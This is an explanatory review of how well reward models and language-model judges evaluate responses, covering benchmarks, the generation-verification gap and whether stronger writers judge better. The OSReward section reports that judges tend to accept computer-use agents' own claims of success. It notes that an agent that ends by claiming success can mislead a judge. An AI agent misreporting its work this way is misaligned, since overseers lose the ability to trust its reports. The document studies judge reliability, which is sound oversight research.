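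The "focus" domain (495 prompts) tests whether a model prefers the response that answers the question. A language model altered each prompt slightly, and responses to the altered prompts became the rejected ones. For a question about the arguments for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, the rejected responses discuss its effects on diplomacy, the environment and public opinion. The researchers checked this method as a whole, not each item.

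Each of the 160 prompts for precise instruction following includes a rule that a program can usually check. One prompt asks for the root meaning of "politics", with an emoji at the end of every sentence. All four responses trace the word to the Greek *politikos*, but only one follows the emoji rule throughout. The same model wrote all four, because otherwise a judge might reasonably prefer a much better answer that broke the rule.

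Suppose a reward model gives the rule-following response 2.1 and the other three 2.4, 1.9 and 1.0. It orders two of the three pairs correctly, which would earn partial credit on a benchmark of pairs. Here it scores zero, because a wrong response got the highest score. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) defines accuracy for the general case of one good response against K worse ones, and here K is 3.

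The sixth domain, "Ties" (102 prompts), has questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. Its score combines two requirements. Every right answer must outscore every wrong one, and the gap between right and wrong answers must exceed the spread among the right ones. Suppose a reward model scores red 3.0, green 2.6, indigo 2.0 and the wrong answer, brown, 1.5. The order is correct, but red leads indigo by 1.0 while indigo leads brown by only 0.5. Training on those scores would reward a model more for switching from indigo to red than for switching from brown to indigo. If brown scored 0.5, the gap would be 1.5 and the reward model would meet both requirements.

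The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so each Ties prompt counts almost five times as much as each Focus prompt.

### Trained reward models against general models

These are some of Malik and colleagues' results, in per cent, all for models of 2025:

| Judge | Average | Factuality | Instructions | Maths | Safety | Focus | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (trained to judge) | 84.1 | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 81.2 |
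| LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B (trained to judge) | 82.1 | 87.2 | 54.4 | 72.7 | 91.3 | 96.8 | 90.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (general) | 79.5 | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 81.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (general) | 77.7 | 67.4 | 57.5 | 85.2 | 90.9 | 84.1 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 (general) | 76.5 | 82.7 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 89.5 | 86.2 | 83.7 |

A specialist model with 8 billion parameters scores higher than the most capable general models of its day. But its lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro shrinks from 4.6 points to 2 without the focus domain. The safety comparison may also be slightly unfair to the general models, because the providers' content filters may have blocked some requests to them.

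In mathematics, by contrast, Gemini 2.5 Pro leads the specialist by 12 points, a gap unlikely to be chance with 183 prompts. Mathematical ability may explain part of the lead, since judging a solution requires it and a small reward model mostly lacks it. But Claude Opus 4, also a strong general model, scored slightly below the specialist, so Gemini's habit of working through the problem before answering may contribute as much to its lead as its knowledge does.

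Better evidence on subject knowledge comes from reward models that Malik and colleagues trained themselves, changing one factor at a time. They first kept the starting model (Tulu 3 8B SFT) and switched from one collection of preference pairs to another. The focus score rose from 71.3% to 93.7%, while the mathematics score changed little, from 62.3% to 60.7%. When they kept the second collection and started from Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, a model known for its mathematics, the mathematics score rose to 71.6%. Trained on both collections, the Qwen-based judge again scored 71.6% in mathematics, about the same as one built on a Llama model ten times its size (69.9%).

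So preference training can teach a judge to notice that a response is off-topic, but its ability to spot a wrong solution depends heavily on the model it starts from. This is some evidence that judging and generating are linked, at least within a subject. An average over domains can also hide differences that matter to a particular user. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro is a better choice for judging mathematics homework than the model at the top of the table.

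Training a judge on several subjects together can make it worse at one of them. Su, Pan and colleagues trained judges from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in *RM-OPD* (October 2026). One trained on mathematics pairs alone scored 62.8% on RewardBench 2's mathematics prompts, while one trained on a mixture of mathematics, code and safety scored 47.0%. Their method trains a specialist for each subject and then has a single student learn from all three. That student scored 54.1%.

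The method reached 79.2% on the same prompts when it started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model of the same size trained for long reasoning. That is slightly above the 2025 specialist's 77.6%, but the scoring differed. Su and colleagues split each item into three pairs and required the judge to choose correctly in all three, so random guessing would score 12.5% instead of 25%.

### Instruction following in 2026

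*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, March 2026) tested judges on longer and more complex instructions than the one-rule prompts in RewardBench 2. Its 842 instructions contain 5.4 constraints on average, and many depend on earlier turns of a conversation or on standing instructions in a system prompt. For each instruction, one model wrote eight responses. Annotators or programs then marked whether each response met each constraint.

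Wen and colleagues ranked one response above another only if it met every constraint the other met and at least one more. For example, they ranked a response that met constraints 1 and 2 above one that met only constraint 1, but did not rank it against one that met only constraint 3. They also dropped pairs in which the responses differed greatly in style or writing quality, or in which the losing response was better written. The finished set has 9,145 ranked pairs.

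The main measure is Kendall's tau, the share of pairs ranked correctly minus the share ranked incorrectly. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one. People working through a checklist of the constraints reached 0.755, or about 88% of pairs ranked correctly if there were no ties. With the same checklist, Gemini 3 Pro reached 0.609 (about 80%), GPT-5.1 0.525 and DeepSeek-V3.2 0.395.

When judges compared whole responses without a checklist, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.513 and no dedicated reward model reached 0.2. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, the leader on RewardBench 2, scored 0.133, which means it ordered roughly 57% of pairs correctly. Wen and colleagues attribute this to poor generalization. The selection of pairs probably contributes too, because it removed large differences in writing quality. A reward model that had learned to recognise generally good responses would then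 have little basis for choosing between the two in a pair.

Judges were much worse at finding violations than at confirming compliance. Wen and colleagues measured each with an F1 score, which falls both when a judge misses cases and when it raises false alarms. Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.909 on constraints that a response had met and 0.681 on those it had broken. Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct, an older open model, scored 0.840 and 0.251. That is hardly better than answering "met" every time, which would score about 0.85 on the first measure and zero on the second, because responses met about three-quarters of the constraints.

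### Judging agents that use computers

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, July 2026) tested 27 models as judges of AI agents operating websites, phones and desktop computers. The judge sees one attempt at a time and decides whether the agent completed its task. It reads the agent's stated reasoning and actions at each step and normally sees the last five screenshots.

The benchmark has 1,019 attempts of up to 100 steps. Three people labelled each one, and two senior reviewers settled disagreements. Since 57% of the attempts failed, a judge that always answered "fail" would score 57%. Claude Opus 4.8 came first with 89.7%, and GPT-5.5 was just behind. The 0.2-point gap between Claude Opus 4.8 and the next judges is about two attempts, so the order at the top means little.

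On a subset of 284 hard cases, Claude Opus 4.8 fell to 69.7% and the average judge to 52%. Part of the fall is due to selection, because the researchers drew most of these cases from attempts on which the annotators had disagreed. Claude recognised about 70% of the successes and 70% of the failures. Always answering "fail" would have matched its overall score, since about 70% of the hard cases are failures, but would have missed every success.

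Most other judges were too lenient. Across all of them, accepting a failed attempt was three times as common as rejecting a successful one. Qwen3-VL-30B accepted nearly every success but detected only 46.3% of the failures, and only 1.5% on the hard cases. The judges seem to rely on the agent's own account of what it did. Removing the text of its reasoning and actions lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average and changed 22.7% of verdicts, while choosing different screenshots moved accuracy by less than half a point. An agent that ends by claiming success can therefore mislead a judge even when the judge has the screenshots.

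Sun and colleagues also trained their own judges on about 100,000 labelled examples. The larger judge scored 85.6% on the full set and 62.7% on the hard cases. Its score on the hard cases was below Claude Opus 4.8's but comparable with GPT-5.4's (63.0%). In this area, unlike on RewardBench 2, the specialist judge had not overtaken the best general models.

### What reasoning before the verdict adds

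Wen and colleagues tested two open models as judges with reasoning switched on and off, which is the cleanest way to measure its effect. Without reasoning, GLM-4.6's score with a checklist fell from 0.422 to 0.284, equivalent to about seven percentage points of pairwise accuracy if there were no ties. Its score for comparing whole responses fell only from 0.270 to 0.253, or about one point. Qwen3-32B lost between one and two points on each task. Reasoning helped in all four comparisons, but it made a large difference only for GLM-4.6 with a checklist.

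Combining several verdicts from the judge by vote also helped. With the checklist, five votes raised GLM-4.6's accuracy from 0.422 to 0.484, and accuracy stopped improving after about seven votes.

For computer-use tasks, Sun and colleagues compared models at stronger and weaker reasoning settings. More reasoning added a few points for the weakest judge and almost nothing for the best ones. The best judges may already reason enough at the ordinary setting, or their remaining mistakes may come from trusting the agent's account, which longer reasoning doesn't correct.

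Su and colleagues' tables allow a different comparison, between judges built on an ordinary model and on one trained for long reasoning. RM-R1 is a judge-training method that other researchers applied to both. All scores are in per cent:

| Judge | RM-Bench maths | RM-Bench safety | RewardBench 2 maths | RewardBench 2 safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 60.0 | 85.1 | 39.9 | 69.8 |
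| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 82.5 | 78.3 | 57.9 | 32.7 |
| RM-R1, from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 63.3 | 91.2 | 55.7 | 72.7 |
| RM-R1, from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 84.1 | 84.3 | 67.8 | 52.2 |

The reasoning models are far better at judging mathematics and worse at judging safety. Training them as judges narrows these differences on RewardBench 2 but doesn't remove them. A plausible reason for the differences is that a model can check a solution by working through it but can't deduce the policy behind a safety label. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, though, because every judge in the table writes a critique before its verdict and the two starting models differ in more than how long they reason.

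Another of Su and colleagues' results has the same problem. When they gave the specialist teachers written criteria for each subject, the student's accuracy rose by 1.7 points, but its average critique also grew from 3,488 to 4,395 tokens. The longer critiques may have caused the improvement, or the student may have learned better criteria.

A judge can also do well without writing out any reasoning. Liu, Zeng and colleagues' scalar reward model based on Qwen3-8B scored 82.6% on RM-Bench, close to the 82.7% of J1-Llama-70B, a reasoning judge nearly nine times larger. On JudgeBench, the scalar model scored 73.4% and J1-Llama-70B scored 60.0%. The scalar model belongs to a series trained on 26 million preference pairs, so the comparison mainly shows that plenty of good data can make up for the lack of reasoning.

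### Reused prompts, tuning and the judging prompt

Many benchmarks take their questions from older tests. RM-Bench uses AlpacaEval for chat and the MATH dataset for mathematics, and PPE's correctness half also draws on MATH. If a judge was trained on these questions and their answers, it may recognise the right response without being able to check it. RewardBench 2 avoided this for the models in its 2025 table by using unpublished prompts. But once a benchmark is public, developers can train later models on it, deliberately or not.

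Developers can also tune a judge to a benchmark without seeing its questions, by keeping whatever training data or settings raise the score. RewardBench results show signs of this. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 scored 93.1% on RewardBench and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 84.2%, but across the six other benchmarks in Liu, Zeng and colleagues' comparison, the reward model averaged 65.1% and Claude 68.5%. Liu, Zeng and colleagues also found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench shared a base model or used very similar training data, so the 20 high scores are closer to a few independent successes than to 20.

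Malik and colleagues trained 17 reward models and report that their scores on RewardBench 2 and its predecessor correlate at 0.97. They deliberately trained some of the 17 on reversed labels, and almost any test would put those at the bottom, so the high correlation doesn't show that the choice of benchmark hardly matters. RewardBench 2 also correlates at 0.89 with PPE's human-preference half across all 17, but among the nine strongest models from the main training set-up, that correlation works out at only about 0.4. Nine is a small number, but developers usually have to choose between good judges.

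Errors that researchers plant are easier to catch than errors that models make on their own. When Malik and colleagues built the factuality domain, they found that reward models did worst if all the rejected responses contained natural errors. They kept some planted errors because there were too few natural ones. The errors in RM-Bench's chat responses are all planted, so its chat scores may overstate how well a judge would catch a model's natural errors.

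For general models, the wording of the judging prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. Frick and colleagues tried two established prompts on the same correctness pairs. Claude 3.5 averaged 68% with the Arena-Hard prompt and 59% with the AlpacaEval prompt, while GPT-4o-mini averaged 63% and 56%. Testing Claude with the AlpacaEval prompt and GPT-4o-mini with the Arena-Hard prompt would therefore have made the smaller model look like the better judge.

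The difference was largest in mathematics, where Claude scored 86% with one prompt and 63% with the other. A lack of reasoning may partly explain the gap. *JudgeBench* includes an Alpaca-style prompt that asks the judge to name its preferred response without requiring an explanation, so the judge can answer without working through the problem. On the coding pairs, Claude scored 54% and 52% with the two prompts, close to chance.

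## Theoretical reasons for judging to be easier or harder than generating

Many researchers expect language models to be better at checking answers than at producing them, and they call the difference the generation-verification gap. Their arguments come from computer science, psychology and learning theory. Arguments from these fields apply to different tasks, and there are also reasons to expect the opposite.

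### Checking a solution and finding one

The computer science argument starts from problems whose solutions are quick to check, such as finding a Hamiltonian cycle in a graph. To check a proposed route through 20 points, a program only has to confirm that it visits each point once and that all 20 steps follow existing connections. Finding a route is harder, because there are about 60 million billion possible routes through 20 points (19!/2). Some algorithms avoid trying them all, but the worst-case running time of every known algorithm still grows exponentially with the number of points.

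The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in polynomial time, meaning the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. The class NP contains those for which every "yes" has a certificate, which is evidence that a program can check in polynomial time. If the problem is whether a graph has a Hamiltonian cycle, the cycle is the certificate. Every problem in P is also in NP, but most researchers believe that some problems in NP are not in P (P ≠ NP). If so, some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rubric Curriculum RL* that anyone with a checker can generate solutions by proposing candidates and testing each one, so the difference between generating and checking is the computation that the search takes.

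P and NP describe how running time grows in the worst case. They don't imply that a particular model will judge one-page answers more accurately than it writes them, and they don't help with tasks that lack certificates. A completed sudoku grid, one of Jason Wei's examples in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, is its own certificate. Another of his examples, a website like Instagram, has no certificate. It takes a team years to build, and Wei argues that checking whether it works is quick, but a quick check covers only what a visitor can see and could easily miss a security hole.

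### Recognition, and one decision instead of many

Psychologists have long distinguished recalling a name from recognising it in a list, and some attribute the two abilities to partly separate mental processes. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) applies this distinction to language models. A model that can't name a country's capital may still accept the right city and reject a wrong one.

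They also give a reason specific to language models why judging may be easier. A verdict is a choice between a few tokens, such as "True" and "False", while an answer is a sequence of tokens from the full vocabulary, in which errors can accumulate. If a model gets each of 200 steps right with probability 0.99 and can't recover from a mistake, the whole answer is right only 13% of the time.

This comparison makes judging look easier than it is. To judge a 200-step derivation reliably, a model may have to examine all 200 steps, even if its verdict is one word. Guessing also inflates judging scores. Davidson and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the score of a judge that always gives the more common verdict. If 10% of the candidate answers are wrong, a judge that accepts everything scores 90%, so a judge with 92% accuracy gets credit for only two percentage points. The difficulty of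 judging also depends on how plausible the wrong answers are, since rejecting "Banana" as the capital of France takes much less knowledge than rejecting "London".

### A judge as a simpler function

Learning theory suggests that a judge may need fewer training examples. Suppose a learner chooses from a finite set H of candidate functions, one of which makes no mistakes. According to a standard bound, the learner can be 95% confident of an error rate below ε after

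N = (ln|H| + 3) / ε

examples. With ε = 0.05, a set of 2²⁰ candidate judges (about a million) requires about 340 examples, and a set of 2²⁰⁰ candidate generators requires about 2,800. If good judges are simpler functions than good generators, a learner can look for them in a smaller set.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, use a version of this argument to explain why training a reward model and then using it for reinforcement learning usually produces better models than training directly on the preference pairs, as direct preference optimization does. This is puzzling because the reward model learns from the same pairs, so it can't add information about what people prefer. Swamy and colleagues also prove that both methods produce the same final model if the reward model and the generator can express the same reward functions and training finds the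 exact optimum.

In their experiments on writing summaries, the two-stage route still had a win rate 10 to 12 points higher than the other route's across a range of dataset sizes. Both routes used the same starting model, preference data and optimiser. In the two-stage route, the model wrote 25 summaries for each prompt, a reward model ranked them, and the top and bottom summaries became a new training pair.

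Swamy and colleagues suggest that a good judge of summaries is simpler than a good writer of them. If so, training can find a simple reward model from relatively few examples, and reinforcement learning only has to search among generators that are optimal for simple reward models. The bound above can't establish this by itself, because such bounds often predict the behaviour of neural networks badly, and a reward model built from the same network as the generator can represent an equally large set of functions. The explanation therefore also has to assume that training favours simple functions even in a large network, and there is some support for this.

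Some of their results suggest that judging summaries is fairly simple. Reward models much smaller than the generator did about as well at best-of-N selection as reward models of the same size, and larger ones did no better. Swamy and colleagues also made two changes that should remove the advantage of the two-stage route. When they limited summaries to two words, which makes writing about as simple as judging, the advantage shrank to about one point. They also replaced the preference labels with ROUGE-L, a metric that roughly counts how many words of a human-written reference summary appear in the same order. A judge that computes ROUGE-L must in effect store the reference summary for every prompt, and a model that has stored a summary can write it out. With ROUGE-L, the two-stage route brought no improvement. Further direct training brought a little, so the scores had not reached their ceiling.

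Both results fit the explanation, but each change may have had other effects. Two-word summaries leave little room for one method to beat another. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model wasn't given the reference summaries, so it may have been a poor judge, which wouldn't help no matter how hard writing was.

The equivalence proof matches reward functions with generators, but it doesn't rule out a difference in difficulty, because converting a generator into a reward is much easier than the reverse. Taking logarithms turns a generator into its implicit reward, whereas turning a reward into the best generator means solving a reinforcement learning problem. In a maze, anyone can score a finished route by checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but producing the route requires knowing which way to turn at each junction. An implicit reward is a sum of scores for individual tokens,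 each of which must reflect how well the response could still turn out. Swamy and colleagues conclude that learning an implicit reward is as hard as learning to generate.

### A test with implicit reward models

If that is right, implicit reward models should be worse judges than scalar ones on tasks where generating is hard. They often are, including in the summary experiments, but Razin and colleagues argue that the difficulty of generating is not the reason.

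They call a reward model a verifier with margin δ if it scores every correct response at least δ above every incorrect one. They prove that an implicit reward model can meet this standard even if its probability of writing a correct response is at most e^(δ/β) times the reference model's. Multiplying the reference model's probability for every correct response by e^(δ/β), then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one, produces such a model. The implicit reward is β times the log of the ratio of the new probability to the reference model's. Rescaling shifts this reward by the same amount for all responses to a prompt, so every correct response scores exactly δ more than every incorrect one.

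Suppose a graph of 20 points has a single Hamiltonian cycle, and the reference model guesses at random among the 60 million billion possible routes. With β = 0.1 and a margin of 2, the multiplier is e²⁰, or about 485 million. The new model ranks every pair correctly, but it writes the cycle about once in 125 million attempts. For larger graphs, the multiplier stays the same while the number of possible routes grows rapidly.

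The theorem establishes only that such a judge can exist, and training might never find it. In the experiment on Hamiltonian cycles, training did find something close to it, an implicit reward model that judged almost perfectly but could not write a single cycle. This model was slightly more accurate than a scalar reward model, which had the same starting model and data and scored 98.0%. One artificial task can't prove that the difficulty of generating never affects judging, but any effect should have appeared here, where generating is much harder than checking.

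Razin and colleagues blame the implicit reward's dependence on particular words. They worked out how one training step on a preference pair changes the score of some other response. If the network's internal representations stay fixed, a scalar reward changes in proportion to

h(new) · (h(chosen) − h(rejected)),

where h is the representation of the prompt and response as a list of numbers, and the dot multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The new response gains if its representation is closer to the chosen response's than to the rejected one's, whatever words it contains. For an implicit reward, the change also depends on which tokens the responses share. Training can even lower the score of a paraphrase of the chosen response, because making one wording more probable takes probability away from others.

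To test this, the researchers used prompts that ask whether a model agrees with a statement. The chosen responses expressed agreement and the rejected ones disagreement. Scalar and implicit reward models both learned the original wordings perfectly. On paraphrases, the scalar models were always right, while the implicit models were right about 2% of the time.

The differences were smaller with ordinary chat data. On new pairs from the training dataset, the scalar models averaged 75% accuracy and the implicit ones 65%. On mathematics and code, the implicit models did better, averaging 72% against 62% for the scalar ones. This reversal fits poorly with the view that having to generate makes implicit reward models less accurate, since correct solutions and working code are hard to write. Dependence on wording doesn't explain the reversal either, and Razin and colleagues don't identify its cause.

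They accept that the generation-verification gap may help explain why models trained with reinforcement learning write better than models trained directly, but their evidence counts against it as an explanation for why implicit reward models are worse judges.

### When there is no certificate

Most preference judgements come without a certificate, meaning evidence that would let a judge quickly confirm the correct verdict. For example, nothing in a response to a medical question lets a judge quickly confirm that it is free of errors. The judge has to search for errors, and failing to find any does little to show that there are none.

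Pairwise benchmarks can overstate how often a judge finds flaws. Suppose one response in each pair has a flaw, and a judge finds it with probability *d*, never sees flaws that aren't there, and guesses when it finds nothing. Its accuracy is d + (1 − d)/2, so a judge that scores 70% finds only 40% of the flaws.

In the blog post *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that the belief that P ≠ NP supports only the modest claim that checking is easier than generating among problems where checking is easy. The post's counterexample is the halting problem. Writing a program that eventually stops is trivial, but no program can decide for every possible program whether it stops. A commenter offered a simpler example. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but confirming that a large number is the product of exactly two primes is very hard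 without knowing them.

Other commenters replied that these examples leave out the certificate. Whoever multiplied the primes can reveal them, and whoever wrote the program can supply a proof that it stops. A person who asks for a program can also reject anything unclear and request another. One commenter compared this to asking for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and, if the pile is too close to six inches to measure easily, asking for a taller one. These replies work well when the aim is to delegate work, but they help less with preference pairs, where the judge normally has to choose between two given responses, however unclear they are.

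One side of the discussion then argued that checking becomes hard when someone may be trying to hide a flaw. It said reviewing a paper seems easier than writing one only because reviewers don't have to catch every mistake. The other side agreed that it is hard to confirm that software is secure, since the defender has to look everywhere for a flaw that an attacker could have hidden in one place. But it argued that a correct claim that a specific flaw exists is easy to check. Jan Leike, another alignment researcher, similarly says in a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, that if a model points out a possible bug, a person can confirm it much more easily than find it alone.

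A bug report is in effect a certificate that code is bad, but code rarely comes with one showing that it is good. One commenter objected that fixing reported bugs one at a time never shows that none are left. But a judge comparing two responses may need only a confirmed flaw in one of them to choose between them.

The commenters also disagreed about what would count as evidence. One argued that people would mostly fail to notice flaws too subtle for them to recognise, so a lack of known examples proves little. The other replied that people can still look for hard cases. He or she had looked at entries to a contest for C programs with hidden malicious behaviour, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out. This commenter added that people can settle a dispute over a software flaw by carrying out the attack. There is seldom a comparable way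 to demonstrate a flaw in advice or an essay.

In a later post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth guesses that Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, thinks checking solutions is generally easy. That is a stronger view than thinking that checking solutions is easier than producing them. The difference matters for AI judges because a model may be unable to check a subtle proof reliably, even if checking it is easier than writing it.

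Another reason to doubt that judging is easier is that models get far more practice at producing text than at assessing it. Pre-training gives a model direct practice at writing by teaching it to predict the next token, while reviews and corrections presumably make up only a small part of the training text. If so, a model could write competent stories and still be poor at telling good ones from bad. Davidson and colleagues mention work by West and colleagues on a "generative AI paradox", in which models seem to generate better than they judge. But practice at writing can also teach a model to judge. When Davidson and colleagues trained models only on sentences stating invented facts, the models could verify the facts before they could recall them.

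### Factual, computational and aesthetic gaps

Davidson and colleagues distinguish three kinds of generation-verification gap. A factual gap exists when a model recognises facts that it can't recall. Researchers can measure it against known answers and trace it to the training sentences that contain each fact. A computational gap exists when finding a solution takes more computation than checking one, as with Hamiltonian cycles. This gap is equally easy to measure, but the skills involved draw on many scattered training examples. An aesthetic gap exists when a model recognises good work that it can't produce, and it has no objective measure.

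These gaps have different causes, so a result about one may not hold for the others. More exposure to a fact can close a factual gap, because a model that knows the fact well can both state and confirm it. Seeing more solved graphs, however, doesn't remove the computation needed to search a new one. Longer reasoning gives a model more time to search, but it can't supply a date that the model never learned.

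For creative writing, Motwani and colleagues argue that a writer has to search for something both good and unlike existing work, while a judge only has to rank the texts it receives. The judge's ranking is approximate, so selecting by it can raise average quality without guaranteeing a good story. They define the gap as a positive selection gain, and prove that the gain from choosing between two samples is a product:

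selection gain = average quality difference × judge's skill above chance.

The judge's skill here is its probability of choosing the better sample minus ½, with more weight on pairs that differ more in quality. Suppose two stories by the same model differ in quality by 0.2 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the judge picks the better one 70% of the time, whatever the size of the difference. The gain is then 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. A perfect judge would gain 0.1.

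A gap in this sense requires only some variety among the samples and a judge that beats chance, so it could exist even if judging stories well were as hard as writing them well. A positive selection gain is useful to developers, but it is weak evidence that judging is easier than generating.

### Predictions for mathematics, facts and creative writing

In mathematics, the difficulty of judging a response depends largely on what the response contains. A formal proof in Lean is a complete certificate that a program can check. A worked solution in ordinary language is a partial certificate, because the judge can follow the steps but has to fill in any gaps. A bare final answer often provides no certificate, so the judge may have to solve the problem itself. The complexity argument therefore implies that a model's own ability to solve the problem will affect its judging accuracy most when the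 responses show the least working. The argument about hidden flaws implies that judges will be better at confirming a specific error than at establishing that a long informal proof has none.

By the recognition argument, judging facts should be easier than generating them when the model has partly learned them, but little or no easier when it has learned them well or never encountered them in training. The learning-theory argument gives less reason to expect an advantage, because a judge of facts has to store them, much as a judge of ROUGE-L has to store reference summaries, and so may not be much simpler than a model that states them. Long responses also bring back the problem of search, since a judge that can assess each claim separately may still miss one invented detail among fifty.

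The complexity argument does not apply to creative writing, which has no exact check. The recognition and learning-theory arguments suggest that judging it is easier than generating it, while the argument from practice suggests that judging is harder. These predictions are hard to test because the labels depend on readers' tastes. The learning-theory argument also implies that a judge may mostly measure length if training favours the simplest function that fits the preference pairs and the readers who labelled them tended to prefer longer stories.

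## Comparisons across models: do better generators judge better?

When researchers rank a varied set of models by how well they write and again by how well they judge, the two rankings usually agree closely. The rankings agree much less when the models are of similar strength. Agreement also doesn't show that skill at one task produces skill at the other.

### Ranking fifteen models twice

In *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025) ranked 15 models as generators and as judges. The models ranged from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 to 72-billion-parameter Qwen models, and included GPT-4o-mini. Each model responded to 805 prompts from AlpacaEval and 500 from Arena-Hard. GPT-4o compared every response with one from an older GPT-4 model, in both orders, and each model's win rate was its score as a generator.

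Each model was shown the same pairs of responses and asked which was better. Its judging score was its agreement with GPT-4o, measured by Cohen's kappa. The models were instructed to give a verdict without explanation, so the scores describe judging without written reasoning.

The researchers compared the two rankings using Spearman's rank correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. The result is 1 if the rankings are identical, around 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. It was 0.971 on Arena-Hard and 0.839 on AlpacaEval. A model's two ranks therefore typically differed by about one place on Arena-Hard and two and a half on AlpacaEval. Leaving out any single model made little difference.

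Liu and colleagues suggest that Arena-Hard gave the higher figure because its prompts are more technical, which makes verdicts more objective. That may be part of the reason, but the correlation was also about 0.94 on WildBench, a more mixed set in which 14% of prompts ask for creative writing.

### The effect of dropping unclear pairs

These correlations exclude every pair for which GPT-4o's preference changed when the order of the two responses was swapped. This removed 58.3% of the AlpacaEval comparisons and 50.7% of those from Arena-Hard. With them included, the correlations fall to 0.743 and 0.793.

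It makes sense to drop these pairs because they can reward a judge for sharing GPT-4o's bias but not for judging well. If GPT-4o picks whichever response comes first, its two labels for the pair contradict each other. A judge that picks the same response in both orders then matches exactly one label, whichever response it picks, while a judge with GPT-4o's position bias matches both.

Still, the high correlations cover only the remaining pairs, which are the clearer ones and make up about half of the comparisons. They don't show that models that write better also judge close pairs better.

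The correlation also depends on which model supplies the labels. When Liu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with each of the 15 models in turn, the stronger ones generally produced higher correlations. Llama 3 70B gave about 0.9 on Arena-Hard, while small models such as Llama 3 8B gave much lower figures. Noisier labels from weak models could explain this, since random labels would produce no correlation.

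### AlignEval: ranking writers by how they judge

If ranking models by how well they judge gives the same order as ranking them by how well they write, a developer can estimate a model's writing ability without evaluating its writing. Liu and colleagues built the AlignEval benchmark on this idea. It consists of 2,671 response pairs from the Arena-Hard experiment on which GPT-4o's verdict was consistent. A new model judges the pairs and is scored on its agreement with GPT-4o's verdicts. A second version uses labels from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Because the labels are fixed, testing another model requires no paid judge, whereas Arena-Hard costs about $20 per model in fees.

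The researchers compared AlignEval's ranking of 23 models with the ranking from Chatbot Arena, which comes from visitors' votes. They used a version of the Arena ranking that adjusts for the style of the responses. They also tried averaging each model's rank on AlignEval with its rank on IFEval, a set of 541 prompts whose instructions, mostly about format, a program can check. These are the rank correlations with Chatbot Arena for AlignEval and several other tests:

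| Test | Alone | Averaged with IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.919 | – |
| AlignEval, GPT-4o labels | 0.856 | 0.946 |
| AlignEval, Claude labels | 0.885 | 0.946 |
| Judging HelpSteer3 pairs, human labels | 0.813 | 0.904 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.905 | 0.946 |
| GPT-4o grading responses to Arena-Hard | 0.911 | 0.958 |
| AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | 0.746 | 0.925 |

AlignEval does better than AlpacaEval, which does examine what the models write, and not much worse than Arena-Hard.

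The table also helps with a weakness of the 15-model experiment, in which GPT-4o set the labels for both writing and judging. A model whose preferences match GPT-4o's would score well on both, so the correlation could partly measure similarity to GPT-4o. The correlation is still high when people decide which models write best, as in Chatbot Arena, and it is 0.813 on the HelpSteer3 pairs, where people also supply the judging labels. Using GPT-4o for both sets of labels therefore can't fully explain the correlation.

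The choice of labeller does affect the rankings of individual models a good deal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks tenth of the 23 models as a judge when GPT-4o supplies the labels and first when Claude 3.7 Sonnet does. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o drops from second place to a tie for seventh with the same change. A developer who used only one set of labels could draw the wrong conclusion about either model.

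### How much the judging test adds

IFEval involves no judging, yet by itself it matches the Chatbot Arena ranking better than either version of AlignEval does. Adding AlignEval to IFEval raises the correlation from 0.919 to 0.946 and reduces the typical error from about 2.7 places to 2.2. The improvement is modest, and with only 23 models it could be partly luck. Adding another judging test, the HelpSteer3 pairs, lowered the correlation to 0.904. Liu and colleagues suggest this may be because its prompts were less carefully selected than Arena-Hard's.

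A partial correlation estimates how well AlignEval would track the Arena ranking among models with equal IFEval scores. Calculated from the published scores, it is slightly below 0.5 for the version with GPT-4o labels, compared with 0.856 without adjusting for IFEval. Much of the information AlignEval gives about a model's writing is therefore already in the model's IFEval score. Some of the remaining correlation is probably real, but 23 models are too few to determine how much.

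### Solving and judging the same questions

AlignEval concerns open-ended writing. *JudgeBench* reports a similar comparison for questions with known answers. Four models from 2024 tried to solve the questions behind its 350 pairs, and the same models judged which of two responses to each question was right. The results, in per cent, were:

| Model | Overall, solving | Overall, judging | Maths, solving | Maths, judging | Coding, solving | Coding, judging |
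|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6 | 64.3 | 60.7 | 66.1 | 88.1 | 64.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.7 | 56.9 | 67.9 | 69.6 | 66.7 | 50.0 |
| GPT-4o | 54.6 | 56.6 | 58.9 | 75.0 | 73.8 | 59.5 |
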